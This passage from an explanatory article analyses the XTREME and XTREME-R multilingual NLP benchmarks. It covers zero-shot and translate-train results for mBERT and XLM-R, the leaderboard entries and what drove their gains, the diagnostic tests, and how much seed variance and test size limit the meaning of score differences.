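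For WikiANN, Hu and colleagues also checked whether mBERT relied on names that appeared in the English training data. In Swahili it correctly labelled 96.3% of the names that shared at least two words with an English training example and 66.6% of the rest. In Indonesian it labelled 89.4% and 58.0% correctly. Names that occur in both languages tend to be short, frequent and in Latin script, which makes them easier to label even without that overlap. When the shared names were compared with other short names, their advantage in Indonesian shrank to 3.6 points. In Swahili it was still at least 26 points against every comparison group, so the model seems to have had trouble with local names in that language.

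### Translation and labels in the target language

A team that has a translation system or some labelled data has alternatives to zero-shot transfer. In translate-train, Hu and colleagues machine-translated the English training data into the target language and fine-tuned mBERT on the result. For question answering they also had to locate the answer in the translated passage, so they put HTML bold tags around it before translating and looked for the tags afterwards. If the tags had disappeared, they searched for the closest match to the separately translated answer, and dropped the example if nothing was close enough. This procedure recovered more than 97% of the answers.

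Translate-test used BERT-Large, an English-only model, on test data translated into English. For three tasks, mBERT could also be fine-tuned on labelled data in the target language, using either 1,000 examples or the full training set. A dash in the table marks a combination without a result.

| Task | Zero-shot mBERT | Translate-train, each language separately | Translate-train, all languages together | Translate-test, BERT-Large | 1,000 target-language examples | In-language training, each language separately | In-language training, all languages together |
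|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 65.4 | 74.6 | 75.1 | 76.8 | – | – | – |
| PAWS-X | 81.9 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 84.4 | – | – | – |
| Tagging | 71.5 | – | – | – | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| WikiANN | 62.2 | – | – | – | 77.9 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| XQuAD | 64.5 / 49.4 | 70.0 / 56.0 | 72.4 / 58.3 | 76.3 / 62.1 | – | – | – |
| MLQA | 61.4 / 44.2 | 65.6 / 48.0 | 67.6 / 49.8 | 72.9 / 55.3 | – | – | – |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 59.7 / 43.9 | 55.1 / 42.1 | 64.2 / 49.3 | 72.1 / 56.0 | 58.7 / 46.5 | 74.5 / 62.7 | 77.6 / 68.0 |

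Translated training data helped mBERT on four of the five tasks where Hu and colleagues tried it. The exception was TyDiQA-GoldP, where fine-tuning on each language separately lowered F1 from 49.3 to 31.9 in Bengali and from 49.6 to 27.4 in Telugu. Fine-tuning on all the translations at once offset the drop on average. Ruder and colleagues observed that by 2021 most of the leading models on XTREME used translated training data.

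Translate-test did best on question answering, but the comparison with mBERT is not quite fair, because translate-test uses BERT-Large, a bigger model that specialises in English. Its reported XNLI average of 76.8 is also doubtful, since the scores for the 15 languages average 74.3, which would put it level with translate-train. XLM-R, without translation, scored 79.2 on XNLI and matched translate-test on XQuAD, but was 7 F1 points behind it on TyDiQA-GoldP.

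Labels in the target language made the biggest difference to the word-labelling tasks. With 1,000 examples, the tagging score rose from 71.5 to 87.6, seven times the gain from replacing mBERT with XLM-R. The full training sets added only another 2.2 points. On WikiANN, training on 1,000 examples still scored 10.4 points below training on the full data, although Hu and colleagues say the smaller set comes close on both tasks.

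On TyDiQA-GoldP, training on 1,000 examples in the target language worked about as well as training on the 3,696 English ones, with F1 a point lower and exact match 2.6 points higher. More English data would not necessarily have helped. *TyDi QA* reports an average F1 of 56.4 on the languages other than English for an mBERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, which has over 20 times as many English examples. Hu and colleagues' model, trained on the smaller English set, averaged 57.7. The questions in TyDi QA, which people wrote without having seen the answer, seem to differ enough from SQuAD's to cancel SQuAD's advantage in size.

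Ruder and colleagues attribute part of the transfer gap to the method, because fine-tuning on English favours English. The results on TyDiQA-GoldP fit this view. With in-language training, mBERT's exact-match score was 63.6 in English and averaged 62.6 in the other languages, so the gap shrank from 22 points to one. Several of the other languages have more training questions than English, which probably explains some of the change.

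### Wikipedia size, language families and scripts

mBERT did better in languages with larger Wikipedias, the text it had learned from. Hu and colleagues measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Between the number of Wikipedia articles and mBERT's score, it was about 0.8 for most tasks, including 0.79 for XNLI. One might suspect that English produces this result on its own, as it has by far the largest Wikipedia and is also the source language. But the XNLI correlation is still 0.78 without English.

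For tagging and WikiANN, the correlation was only about 0.35. Hu and colleagues inferred that, on tasks that depend on syntax, models could not fully use what they had learned in pretraining. The correlations were mostly lower for XLM-R (0.50 for XQuAD and 0.14 for TyDiQA-GoldP), as expected for a model trained on web text.

The size of a language's Wikipedia may not explain how well models transfer to it, since many of the largest Wikipedias are in languages related to English. *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (2020) gives some evidence that size itself matters. It compares mBERT with a simpler baseline on finding names, training both in each language tested, so similarity to English matters less. In a group of languages with very small Wikipedias, including Yoruba, mBERT averaged 82.2 and the baseline 93.1. In a group with much larger ones, including Bulgarian and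 Greek, mBERT led 91.3 to 84.7.

mBERT transferred best to languages in the Germanic, Romance and Slavic branches of Indo-European. It did worst on Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, and Kra-Dai languages, which include Thai. XLM-R did worst on Sino-Tibetan, Japonic, Koreanic and Niger-Congo languages. Several of these families have only one or two languages in XTREME, so a family's result may reflect only a single language, such as Thai or Japanese. mBERT's scores in seven languages show how much the ranking of languages changes with the task.

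| Language | Wikipedia articles (millions) | XNLI | Tagging | WikiANN | Tatoeba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.37 | 70.0 | 85.2 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Spanish | 1.56 | 73.5 | 86.9 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 1.24 | 69.3 | 53.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Japanese | 1.18 | – | 49.2 | 29.0 | 42.0 |
| Mandarin | 1.09 | 67.8 | 61.6 | 42.7 | 71.6 |
| Thai | 0.13 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 49.7 | – | 67.5 | 11.5 |

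Mandarin, which has a large Wikipedia, scored well on the two tasks about sentence meaning but poorly on finding names. Swahili had the opposite results. It uses Latin script, so many names look the same as in English, but mBERT had seen little Swahili text. Hu and colleagues suggest that some of the trouble with Chinese and Japanese comes from how the models split text into pieces and from having too few Chinese characters in the shared vocabulary. Script cannot fully explain the tagging results, because Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet and scored 53.2.

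More training text closed some of these gaps. On XNLI, XLM-R reached 77.4 in Thai and 71.2 in Swahili, over 20 points above mBERT in both. The extra text did not help with recognizing Thai names, where XLM-R's F1 was 1.3.

Later research has found no one property of a language that consistently predicts transfer. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) covers 263 languages on tagging, grammatical parsing and topic classification, and finds that the similarity measure that best predicts transfer depends on the task. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), in its review of earlier work, calls linguistic closeness an inconsistent predictor and notes that transfer can be competitive between languages that share neither a family nor a script.

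## Why did XTREME become the standard, and what raised its scores?

XTREME caught on partly because it takes little compute to run. A team needs six fine-tuning runs for the nine tasks, since XQuAD and MLQA share a training set and the two retrieval tasks use none. Hu and colleagues picked tasks on which a model can be trained in less than a day on one GPU, and each run gives scores in every language the task covers. Fine-tuning separately in each language would take 40 runs for WikiANN alone.

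Google also published the code. One script downloads most of the data, and another fine-tunes a model when given the names of the model and task. The code supported mBERT, XLM and XLM-R from the start. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers the datasets as a ready-made package. A team that completes all nine tasks gets a single overall score and a place in a public ranking.

Yaobo Liang and colleagues released a rival benchmark, XGLUE, in the same year. Ruder and colleagues describe it as covering fewer and less varied languages but including tasks in which the model writes text. Those tasks probably counted against it in 2020, when most multilingual models were encoders and could not write text without an added component. To compare variety, Ruder and colleagues computed the entropy of each of 103 linguistic traits, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the benchmark's languages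 with value k. Entropy is zero when all the languages share one value and highest when they are spread evenly across the values. XTREME averaged 0.43 and XGLUE 0.35. The two were almost level (0.38 and 0.37) on a simpler index, the number of language families divided by the number of languages, but that ratio falls whenever a benchmark adds a language from a family it already covers.

### Who competed

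Google Research lists 26 models in the XTREME ranking. Hu and colleagues tested four of them, and other teams submitted the remaining 22. Eight companies account for 17 of those 22, led by Microsoft with six and Alibaba with three. New York University is the only university named, and four entries give no affiliation. Twelve of the submissions date from 2021, five from 2022 and one from 2023.

Companies publicized taking first place on XTREME. In October 2020 Microsoft announced that its T-ULRv2 model had beaten Alibaba's VECO by 3.5 points. A year later Microsoft retook first place with T-ULRv5, 1.7 points ahead of the runner-up, and the trade publication MultiLingual covered it in *Microsoft Turing Model Tops NLP Leaderboard*. In 2022 Microsoft reported that T-ULRv6 was the first multilingual model to lead both XTREME and GLUE.

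The table shows selected entries with their scores for the four groups of tasks.

| Model | Submitted | Overall | Sentence pairs | Word labelling | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | baseline | 68.2 | 82.8 | 69.0 | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| X-STILTs (New York University) | June 2020 | 73.5 | 83.9 | 69.4 | 67.2 | 76.5 |
| FILTER (Microsoft) | September 2020 | 77.0 | 87.5 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 84.4 |
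| T-ULRv2 (Microsoft) | October 2020 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 89.3 |
| ERNIE-M (Baidu) | January 2021 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 75.6 | 72.3 | 91.9 |
| T-ULRv5 (Microsoft) | November 2021 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 93.7 |
| T-ULRv6 (Microsoft) | September 2022 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 94.4 |
| VECO 2.0 (Alibaba) | March 2023 | 85.8 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 94.9 |
| Human estimate | – | 93.3 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 87.8 | none |

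VECO 2.0, the latest entry, also has the highest score. On the three task groups that the human score covers, it averages 84.2, which is 9.1 points below human performance. XLM-R was 21.9 points below on the same groups, and ERNIE-M was 14.7 below. The gap between VECO 2.0's overall score and the human score is smaller, at 7.5 points, because the human score leaves out retrieval, the group in which models do best.

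The ranking is an incomplete history because teams could replace their entries. For instance, Microsoft's 1.7-point lead in 2021 implies a score of about 83.7 for T-ULRv5, but the ranking now lists it at 84.5 with a later date.

Not everyone ran the whole benchmark. Google's RemBERT, a more efficient relative of mBERT, beat XLM-R by 1.3 points on sentence pairs, 4.3 on word labelling and 6.3 on question answering. It has no retrieval results, so its overall score is 56.1, below mBERT's. That score is a poor guide for anyone choosing a model for question answering.

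### Retrieval and the rise to 81.4

By April 2021 the best overall score was 81.4, which was 13.2 points above XLM-R. Ruder and colleagues found the improvement concentrated in retrieval, which makes up two ninths of the overall score. Retrieval rose 31.1 points, from 61.6 for XLM-R to 92.7 for VECO, which adds 6.9 points overall, or 52% of the 13.2. Ruder and colleagues report a rise of 45 points because they start from mBERT's retrieval score of 47.7. That would add 10 points overall, or three quarters of the 13.2, but the 13.2 is measured from XLM-R, not mBERT.

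This assumes that the model at 81.4 did about as well on retrieval as VECO. Ruder and colleagues do not name that model, and the ranking no longer lists it. ERNIE-M, half a point lower, has a score for every group, so the table can split its lead over XLM-R exactly by group. The table also splits VECO 2.0's lead over ERNIE-M. The points columns show how much each group added to the overall score.

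| Task group | Weight | XLM-R to ERNIE-M: group gain | Points overall | ERNIE-M to VECO 2.0: group gain | Points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2/9 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Word labelling | 2/9 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Question answering | 3/9 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Retrieval | 2/9 | 30.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| All | 1 | – | 12.7 | – | 4.9 |

Retrieval accounts for 53% of the first rise and about 13% of the second. Once retrieval scores were above 90, they had little room to improve, and most of the later progress came from word labelling and question answering. Ruder and colleagues wrote that scores on those two groups had improved "only slightly" by 2021. That is fair for word labelling, but question answering, which has the largest weight in the overall score, had gained ten points over XLM-R.

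The gains were also uneven across languages. On Tatoeba, the best models of 2021 still did poorly in Swahili, Javanese and Tagalog, although they scored well in most other languages. Tagging scores barely changed and were still low in Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba.

Creative, a Microsoft submission from September 2021, has an oddly high word-labelling score of 90.8. That is 6.2 points above VECO 2.0, though Creative did worse than XLM-R on question answering. When Hu and colleagues trained mBERT on labelled data from all the languages together, its two word-labelling scores averaged 90.3. Creative's similar score raises the suspicion that it was also trained on labels in the target languages, but the ranking does not describe its method.

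### Training on another English task first

The first big improvement needed no new pretraining. In *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (2020), Phang, Calixto and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on an intermediate task in English and then on the XTREME task. They tried nine intermediate tasks, including MNLI (the English data behind XNLI), SQuAD, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a paragraph) and QQP (deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same). They trained each version three times and reported the median.

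| Intermediate task | XNLI | Tagging | TyDiQA-GoldP (F1) | BUCC | Tatoeba | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (XLM-R's score) | 80.1 | 75.7 | 65.6 | 71.5 | 31.0 | 67.2 |
| MNLI | −1.2 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +20.0 | +48.8 | +7.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | −1.6 | −1.1 | +10.4 | +19.3 | +43.4 | +8.2 |
| HellaSwag | −7.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +20.3 | +47.6 | +7.0 |
| QQP | −4.4 | −6.5 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +49.5 | −1.5 |
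| All nine together | −0.9 | −1.0 | +5.8 | +19.6 | +49.9 | +8.7 |

Training on MNLI raised the overall score only through retrieval. Gains on BUCC and Tatoeba added 7.6 points overall, while the other seven tasks together lost slightly. Training on all nine tasks also helped elsewhere, but retrieval still accounts for 89% of the gain. SQuAD 2.0 is the clearest exception, since it added ten points on TyDiQA-GoldP, where the English training set is small.

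The retrieval gains make sense because XLM-R was pretrained to predict missing words, which did not push it to put the meaning of a whole sentence into one vector. Training it to judge whether one sentence entails another encourages it to do so. XLM-R had already learned to represent its languages similarly, so training in English also helped with the others.

More than half of the Tatoeba gain only makes up for a lower baseline, since Phang and colleagues got 31.0 for plain XLM-R, where Hu and colleagues had reported 57.3. The benchmark's second edition gives a cleaner comparison. Ruder and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on SQuAD before testing it on Tatoeba, and it reached 77.3, 20 points above Hu and colleagues' figure.

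For their submission, Phang and colleagues used the best intermediate task for each target task and gained 5.4 points over XLM-R. They had compared the intermediate tasks by average score across languages, so the choice seems to have relied on labels in the target languages. This is a bigger problem for XQuAD, TyDiQA and Tatoeba, which don't have development sets separate from their test sets.

Phang and colleagues had worried that so much English training would make the model forget its other languages. They tried mixing in more pretraining on text in all 40 languages, and translating three of the intermediate datasets into German, Russian and Swahili. Neither consistently did better than intermediate training in English alone.

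### Pretraining on translated sentence pairs

The next group of models used parallel data during pretraining. In translation language modelling, the model reads a sentence and its translation as one string with some words blanked out. For example, given "The train was ___" and "Der Zug hatte Verspätung", the model can use the German sentence to predict "late", so it learns to connect words across the two languages.

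T-ULRv5 turned this into a detection task. A small network called the generator fills the blanks in a translation pair, sometimes wrongly. A second network, the discriminator, then classifies each word as original or replaced. Microsoft kept only the discriminator for fine-tuning. In a comparison of 12-layer models trained on the same text, this method reached a given accuracy on XNLI 130 times faster than the older one.

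Other teams worked on whole sentences. T-ULRv2 and Alibaba's HiCTL used a contrastive objective, which in its usual form is

L = −log [ exp(u · v⁺) / Σᵥ exp(u · v) ],

where u is the vector of a sentence, v⁺ is the vector of its translation, and the sum runs over that translation and a set of unrelated sentences. The loss is small when a sentence lies much closer to its translation than to anything else. Tatoeba and BUCC measure almost exactly that, so it is hardly surprising that retrieval scores rose. Ruder and colleagues concluded that parallel data helps retrieval by making pretraining resemble the test, and that it does not significantly improve the other tasks.

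The training objective mattered more than the amount of parallel data. MMTE, the translation encoder that Hu and colleagues tested, was trained on 25 billion sentence pairs but scored 48.9 on retrieval, about the same as mBERT, which used no parallel data. VECO was trained on 6.4 million pairs and scored 92.7.

Until early 2021, scores on XTREME rose without larger models. XLM-R, X-STILTs, FILTER, VECO, T-ULRv2 and ERNIE-M all have 559 million parameters. Later models were larger, with 2.2 billion parameters in T-ULRv5 and 4.6 billion in T-ULRv6. T-ULRv6 was also trained on sentence pairs without English, such as Hindi with Urdu or Swahili with Arabic. It scored 86.1 on XNLI, higher than mT5 with 13 billion parameters (85.0) and the largest XLM-R with 10.7 billion (83.1).

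Fine-tuning a model for XTREME still took a day on one GPU, but competing for the top of the ranking had come to require far more computation. Pretraining T-ULRv5 took a little under two weeks on 256 GPUs, or up to about 3,600 GPU-days.

### Translated labels and the zero-shot condition

By 2021, most leading entries also used translate-train. If a model has learned inference from 392,702 English pairs and their Swahili translations, it is debatable whether its Swahili score still measures zero-shot transfer.

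Translate-train, which trains a model on translated task data, is not zero-shot transfer in the strict sense, because the model has seen labelled examples of the task in the target language, such as Swahili. It could be called zero-shot more loosely, since nobody has labelled anything in that language by hand. The rules allow either reading. Hu and colleagues suggested using no labelled data for a target task beyond what the benchmark provides, and Google provides the translated training sets with the benchmark. In their own results, Hu and colleagues reported translate-train separately from zero-shot transfer, but the public ranking mixes the two and does not show which entries used translations.

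This matters because the same pretrained model can get very different scores. Translations raised mBERT's XNLI score by nearly ten points, and that gain came from knowledge in the translation system. Ruder and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the ranking compares "models + data". The effect is smaller for stronger models. Translations raised mT5's score from 84.8 to 87.5 on XNLI and by about one point on MLQA.

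A high place on the ranking is therefore good evidence that a team can build an accurate Swahili classifier without Swahili annotators. It is weaker evidence about what the model learned from unlabelled text. It also provides little evidence about languages that lack a good translation system, such as Quechua, for which Google's researchers had none when they prepared the second edition.

### XTREME-R

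Ruder and colleagues released that second edition, XTREME-R (for "revisited"), in April 2021. It has ten tasks in 50 languages. The ten new languages are Azerbaijani, Gujarati, Haitian Creole, Lithuanian, Polish, Punjabi, Cusco Quechua, Romanian, Ukrainian and Wolof. Wolof had about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with 30,000 for Yoruba, which had the fewest of the original languages.

XTREME-R dropped PAWS-X and BUCC because models had little left to gain on them and both covered only a few, fairly similar languages. It added three harder tasks.

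In XCOPA, a model reads a sentence and chooses which of two others is its more plausible cause or effect. An invented example is "Her phone battery was empty", with the choices "She couldn't call a taxi" and "She bought a newspaper". Translators put the English original into 11 languages. Guessing gives 50% accuracy and people score 97.6%. XLM-R scored 69.2% and mT5 74.9%, but neither scored above 55% in Quechua.

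The other two tasks, LAReQA and Mewsli-X, test retrieval differently from Tatoeba. In Tatoeba, all the candidates are in English, so a model can succeed even if it tends to place sentences in the same language close together. LAReQA pools 13,014 candidate sentences in 11 languages. Each question has a correct answer in every language, and the model should rank all 11 above every wrong answer. In Mewsli-X, the model is given a name in a news article and has to find the one matching description among a million, each written in one of the 50 languages. The score for a name is 1 divided by the rank of the right description, or 0 if that description falls outside the top 20.

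XLM-R scored 40.7 on LAReQA and 45.7 on Mewsli-X, against 77.3 on Tatoeba. On Mewsli-X it scored 83.6 when the article and the description were in the same language, and 35.5 when they were not. mBERT did slightly better than XLM-R within a language (85.7) and worse across languages (25.8). These models evidently still group text partly by language, which the high retrieval scores on the old benchmark had hidden.

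XTREME-R made two of the old tasks more realistic. For tagging, it supplies the full text of each sentence as well as a list of words. For WikiANN, it supplies only the text, so the model has to find the word boundaries itself. Ruder and colleagues also changed the advice on tuning, recommending the development set of a single target language because results tuned on English had varied too much between studies.

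XLM-R scored 65.3 overall on the new benchmark, mT5 64.6 and mBERT 54.1. The original XTREME's formula would give XLM-R 63.9 for the same task scores. mT5 led on every classification and question-answering task but came second overall, mostly because it scored 45.7 on Tatoeba, a retrieval task. Ruder and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune mT5 directly for the retrieval tasks, so its Tatoeba score is not a fair test of the model.

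Submissions to XTREME-R must include the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining data, so that users can find, for example, the best small model. As a first step, Ruder and colleagues filled in these details for the old ranking, but teams had reported their data in different units, so the table mixes tokens, gigabytes and sentence pairs. Their figures for mT5 are also inconsistent, with one trillion tokens of training text in the table and 6.3 trillion tokens for its corpus in another appendix.

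### The diagnostic tests

XTREME-R also comes with MultiCheckList, a set of very simple reading tests in 50 languages. Ruder and colleagues wrote templates such as "{name 1} is {smaller} than {name 2}" and paid $4,360 to have around 550 words translated into 49 languages. A program then filled in the blanks to make 200 cases per test and language. There are six tests:

- comparisons ("Don is smaller than William. Who is smaller?")
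- intensifiers (Tim is optimistic about a project and John is very optimistic; who is least optimistic?)
- properties (a camera is purple and tiny; what colour is it?)
- jobs and nationalities (Hugo is a salesman and Nigerian; what is his job?)
- animals and vehicles (Joachim has an iguana and an SUV; what vehicle does he have?)
- a variant of the last test (Markus bought an iguana and Oliver a minivan; who bought a vehicle?)

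They fine-tuned XLM-R on English SQuAD and counted its errors. The table gives the error rates in per cent for some of the languages.

| Language | Comparisons | Intensifiers | Properties | Jobs | Vehicles | Vehicles, variant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 10.7 | 79.8 | 34.1 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 23.2 |
| English | 7.0 | 90.4 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| Turkish | 100.0 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 0.5 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 48.8 |
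| Swahili | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 83.0 |
| Thai | 91.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.0 | 85.1 |
| Wolof | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 50 | 47.3 | 90.9 | 64.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 | 32.8 | 52.4 |

XLM-R failed on intensifiers in nearly every language, including English, so transfer did not cause that failure. Its other English errors were mostly on properties, where it could not tell colour from size. Other failures were specific to particular languages. In Turkish, for example, it could tell a job from a nationality almost perfectly but got every comparison wrong.

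The Thai result is the most surprising, because XLM-R failed 85% of these much easier tests even though its F1 on XQuAD was 75.4 in Thai, close to its average of 77.2 over all languages. Some of these failures may be due to the tests. Ruder and colleagues admit that filled-in templates can read unnaturally, and give a Japanese example. An answer also counts as a failure when it contains too much text, as when XLM-R replied "purple and tiny" to the German question about the camera's colour. Even so, a model that had really learned to read Thai questions should do better, and the XQuAD score does not reveal the problem.

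Error rates were highest in languages with little or no pretraining text, at 97% or more in Quechua, Haitian Creole, Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof. mBERT did much worse overall, with error rates above 85% on four of the six tests, and it failed every English comparison.

For the existing tasks, Ruder and colleagues adapted ExplainaBoard, a tool that splits a test set by features such as answer length or question type. They found that ERNIE-M did best on short answers in almost every language, and in Greek its score was more than 40 points lower on long ones. ERNIE-M beat XLM-R by a wide margin on XQuAD overall, but in English XLM-R was better on long questions and long answers.

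### Why English stayed, and the warning about rankings

XTREME-R kept training in English only, although Ruder and colleagues knew that training in the target language gives better results. They argued that zero-shot transfer is still the most effective way to measure how much a model knows about other languages before it is trained on a task. Many languages also had no training data for these tasks, and they called for training sets in more languages. XTREME-UP, a later benchmark in the series, dropped the assumption that a language has no labeled data.

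The first of these arguments fits poorly with the use of translated training data. If the aim is to measure what pretraining gave the model, entries that add translations should have their own ranking. XTREME-R ranks entries separately by task and by language, and its metadata includes the amount of fine-tuning data, but Ruder and colleagues did not propose a separate ranking for entries that add translations.

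XTREME-R warned that new benchmarks encourage researchers to pursue higher scores "on aggregate metrics", and that a "superhuman" score may lead outsiders to believe that a model has "solved language". It introduced diagnostic tests and ExplainaBoard in the hope that they would prevent this. But the old XTREME ranking stayed open, and 13 of its 22 outside entries, including all of the top ten, came after the warning.

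## How reliable are the scores and the rankings?

In May 2021, the top three models on the XTREME ranking were VECO at 81.1, ERNIE-M at 80.9 and T-ULRv2 at 80.7, according to Shavrina and Malykh. Only 0.2 points separated each model from the next. Each team submits a single set of predictions, so the ranking does not show how much a score would change if the team fine-tuned its model again. It would change somewhat, because the added classification layer starts from random weights and the examples come in random order. Both depend on a number called the random seed.

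### One model, many results

*Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared four papers that had fine-tuned mBERT on English documents from MLDoc, a news classification dataset, and tested it in other languages. The papers reported similar accuracy in English, from 93.2% to 94.2%, but their results ranged from 56.5% to 73.2% in Japanese and from 72.6% to 83.0% in French. No paper had the best results in every language, and the one with the highest Chinese score had the lowest Japanese score.

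To see how much of this could be due to chance, Keung and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT ten times on MLDoc and ten times on XNLI, changing only the random seed. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after every 2% of the training data. From each run they kept the checkpoint that did best on the English development set, as was standard practice. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the ten runs.

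| Dataset and language | Lowest | Highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc, English development set | 96.8 | 97.7 | 0.9 |
| MLDoc, French | 63.4 | 78.4 | 15.0 |
| MLDoc, Chinese | 62.6 | 70.2 | 7.6 |
| MLDoc, Spanish | 77.7 | 82.3 | 4.6 |
| XNLI, English development set | 81.9 | 82.8 | 0.9 |
| XNLI, Thai | 51.0 | 55.3 | 4.3 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 47.8 | 50.9 | 3.1 |
| XNLI, Turkish | 60.3 | 61.9 | 1.6 |

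XTREME includes XNLI but not MLDoc, so the XNLI rows are the better guide to its scores. The spread averages 2.7 points across all 14 of XNLI's target languages. Question answering may be less stable. Keung and colleagues found that three papers reported F1 scores for mBERT on MLQA that differed by 2.8 points in English and by more than 6 in Arabic and Hindi, although the papers may also have used different settings.

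Varying the training settings and random seed together can also produce wide differences in how well a model recognizes names. In *Model Selection for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Chen and Ritter (2020) fine-tuned 60 copies of mBERT to recognize names in English text, using several learning rates, training lengths and seeds. The models' F1 scores on Spanish ranged from about 70 to 78.

### Why the English development set is a poor guide

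Choosing a checkpoint on English data makes sense only if checkpoints that do better in English also do better in the target language. Keung and colleagues tested this with a measure they call directional agreement. They drew random pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy on the target-language test set differed by at least half a point, then counted how often the checkpoint that scored higher on the test set also scored higher on the development set. Picking at random would give 50% agreement.

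| XNLI test language | Agreement with the English development set | Agreement with the target-language development set |
|---|---|---|
| French | 88% | 87% |
| Spanish | 76% | 78% |
| Thai | 56% | 93% |
| Swahili | 44% | 87% |
| Vietnamese | 42% | 93% |
| Turkish | 35% | 85% |

For French and Spanish, the English development set worked as well as development data in the language itself. For Turkish it was worse than chance, because Turkish accuracy usually fell when English accuracy rose. On MLDoc, the English development set was close to chance for most languages.

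Keung and colleagues believe that as mBERT learns the task from English alone, it loses some of what it learned about other languages in pretraining, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In one MLDoc run, Spanish accuracy rose along with English while Japanese accuracy fell. XNLI has the same content in every language, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain the Turkish result. Still, they inferred forgetting from the pattern of scores and did not test for it directly. Turkish accuracy could also fall if the model's Turkish vectors stayed the same but the classification layer came to rely on features found only in English ones.

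More recent studies also find that fine-tuning can lower scores in other languages, though none of them isolates the cause. In *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned XLM-R to decide whether a phrase such as "passed away" is a euphemism or literal. After training on English euphemisms that have Turkish equivalents, it reached an F1 of 68 on the corresponding Turkish ones. A simple classifier using XLM-R's vectors without fine-tuning reached 72. Biyik and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reduce transfer. But the simple classifier seems to have learned from Turkish labels, which would give it an advantage unrelated to forgetting. On Turkish euphemisms without an English equivalent, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher, at 70 against 68.

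*CroCo* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two text-generating models on translated examples lowered their scores in nearly every language, by as much as 11.3 points in Italian. One of the models also scored lower, by up to 12.1 points, on all 11 datasets in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, three languages absent from the fine-tuning data. The training examples were in several languages, so a model can evidently get worse at other languages even when it is not trained only on English. However, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a translation system on some languages can either improve or worsen its performance in the others.

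### How large a difference means something

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model would get a share p of all possible questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

An XNLI test has 5,010 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 0.67 points, so its score would fall within 1.3 points of its true accuracy on 95% of such tests. Two models that took separate tests of this size would have to differ by about 1.9 points (1.96 × 0.67 × √2) for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In practice both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one of the two is right on 20% of the questions, a difference of about 1.2 points is enough.

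A gap of 2.5 points on XNLI is therefore statistically significant. But mBERT's scores varied by more than that across ten runs in eight of the 14 languages (Keung and colleagues count seven, but their own figures show eight). A significance test of this kind can show that one fine-tuned copy of a model is better than another, but not that the method behind it is better, because the same method might have scored lower with another seed. Keung and colleagues warn that some claims of record performance may be due only to a lucky run.

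Earlier papers had reported gains from a further training step that pulls together the vectors of words that translate each other. *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) retested two such methods on four tasks, with five seeds and a million sentence pairs for most languages. On XNLI, plain mBERT averaged 70.1 over nine languages, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between seeds, and the two methods averaged 70.0 and 69.7. One of them raised the tagging score by 1.2 points but lowered the name-finding score by 4.0. Wu and Dredze's own method beat plain mBERT on XNLI by less than one standard deviation, while switching to XLM-R Large raised the average to 80.4.

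Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the noise in the overall XTREME score. For XLM-R Large, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points on XNLI, 0.5 on part-of-speech tagging and 1.4 on named-entity recognition. *Free Lunch* (Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš, 2023) reported 1.0 on TyDiQA-GoldP with a smaller XLM-R. The estimate assumes 0.6 for PAWS-X, 1.0 each for XQuAD and MLQA, and none for retrieval, which needed no fine-tuning in the original set-up. It also assumes that XQuAD and MLQA scores rise and fall together, because both tasks use the same fine-tuned model. The overall score then has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, and two entries would have to differ by about 0.9 for their order to be reasonably certain.

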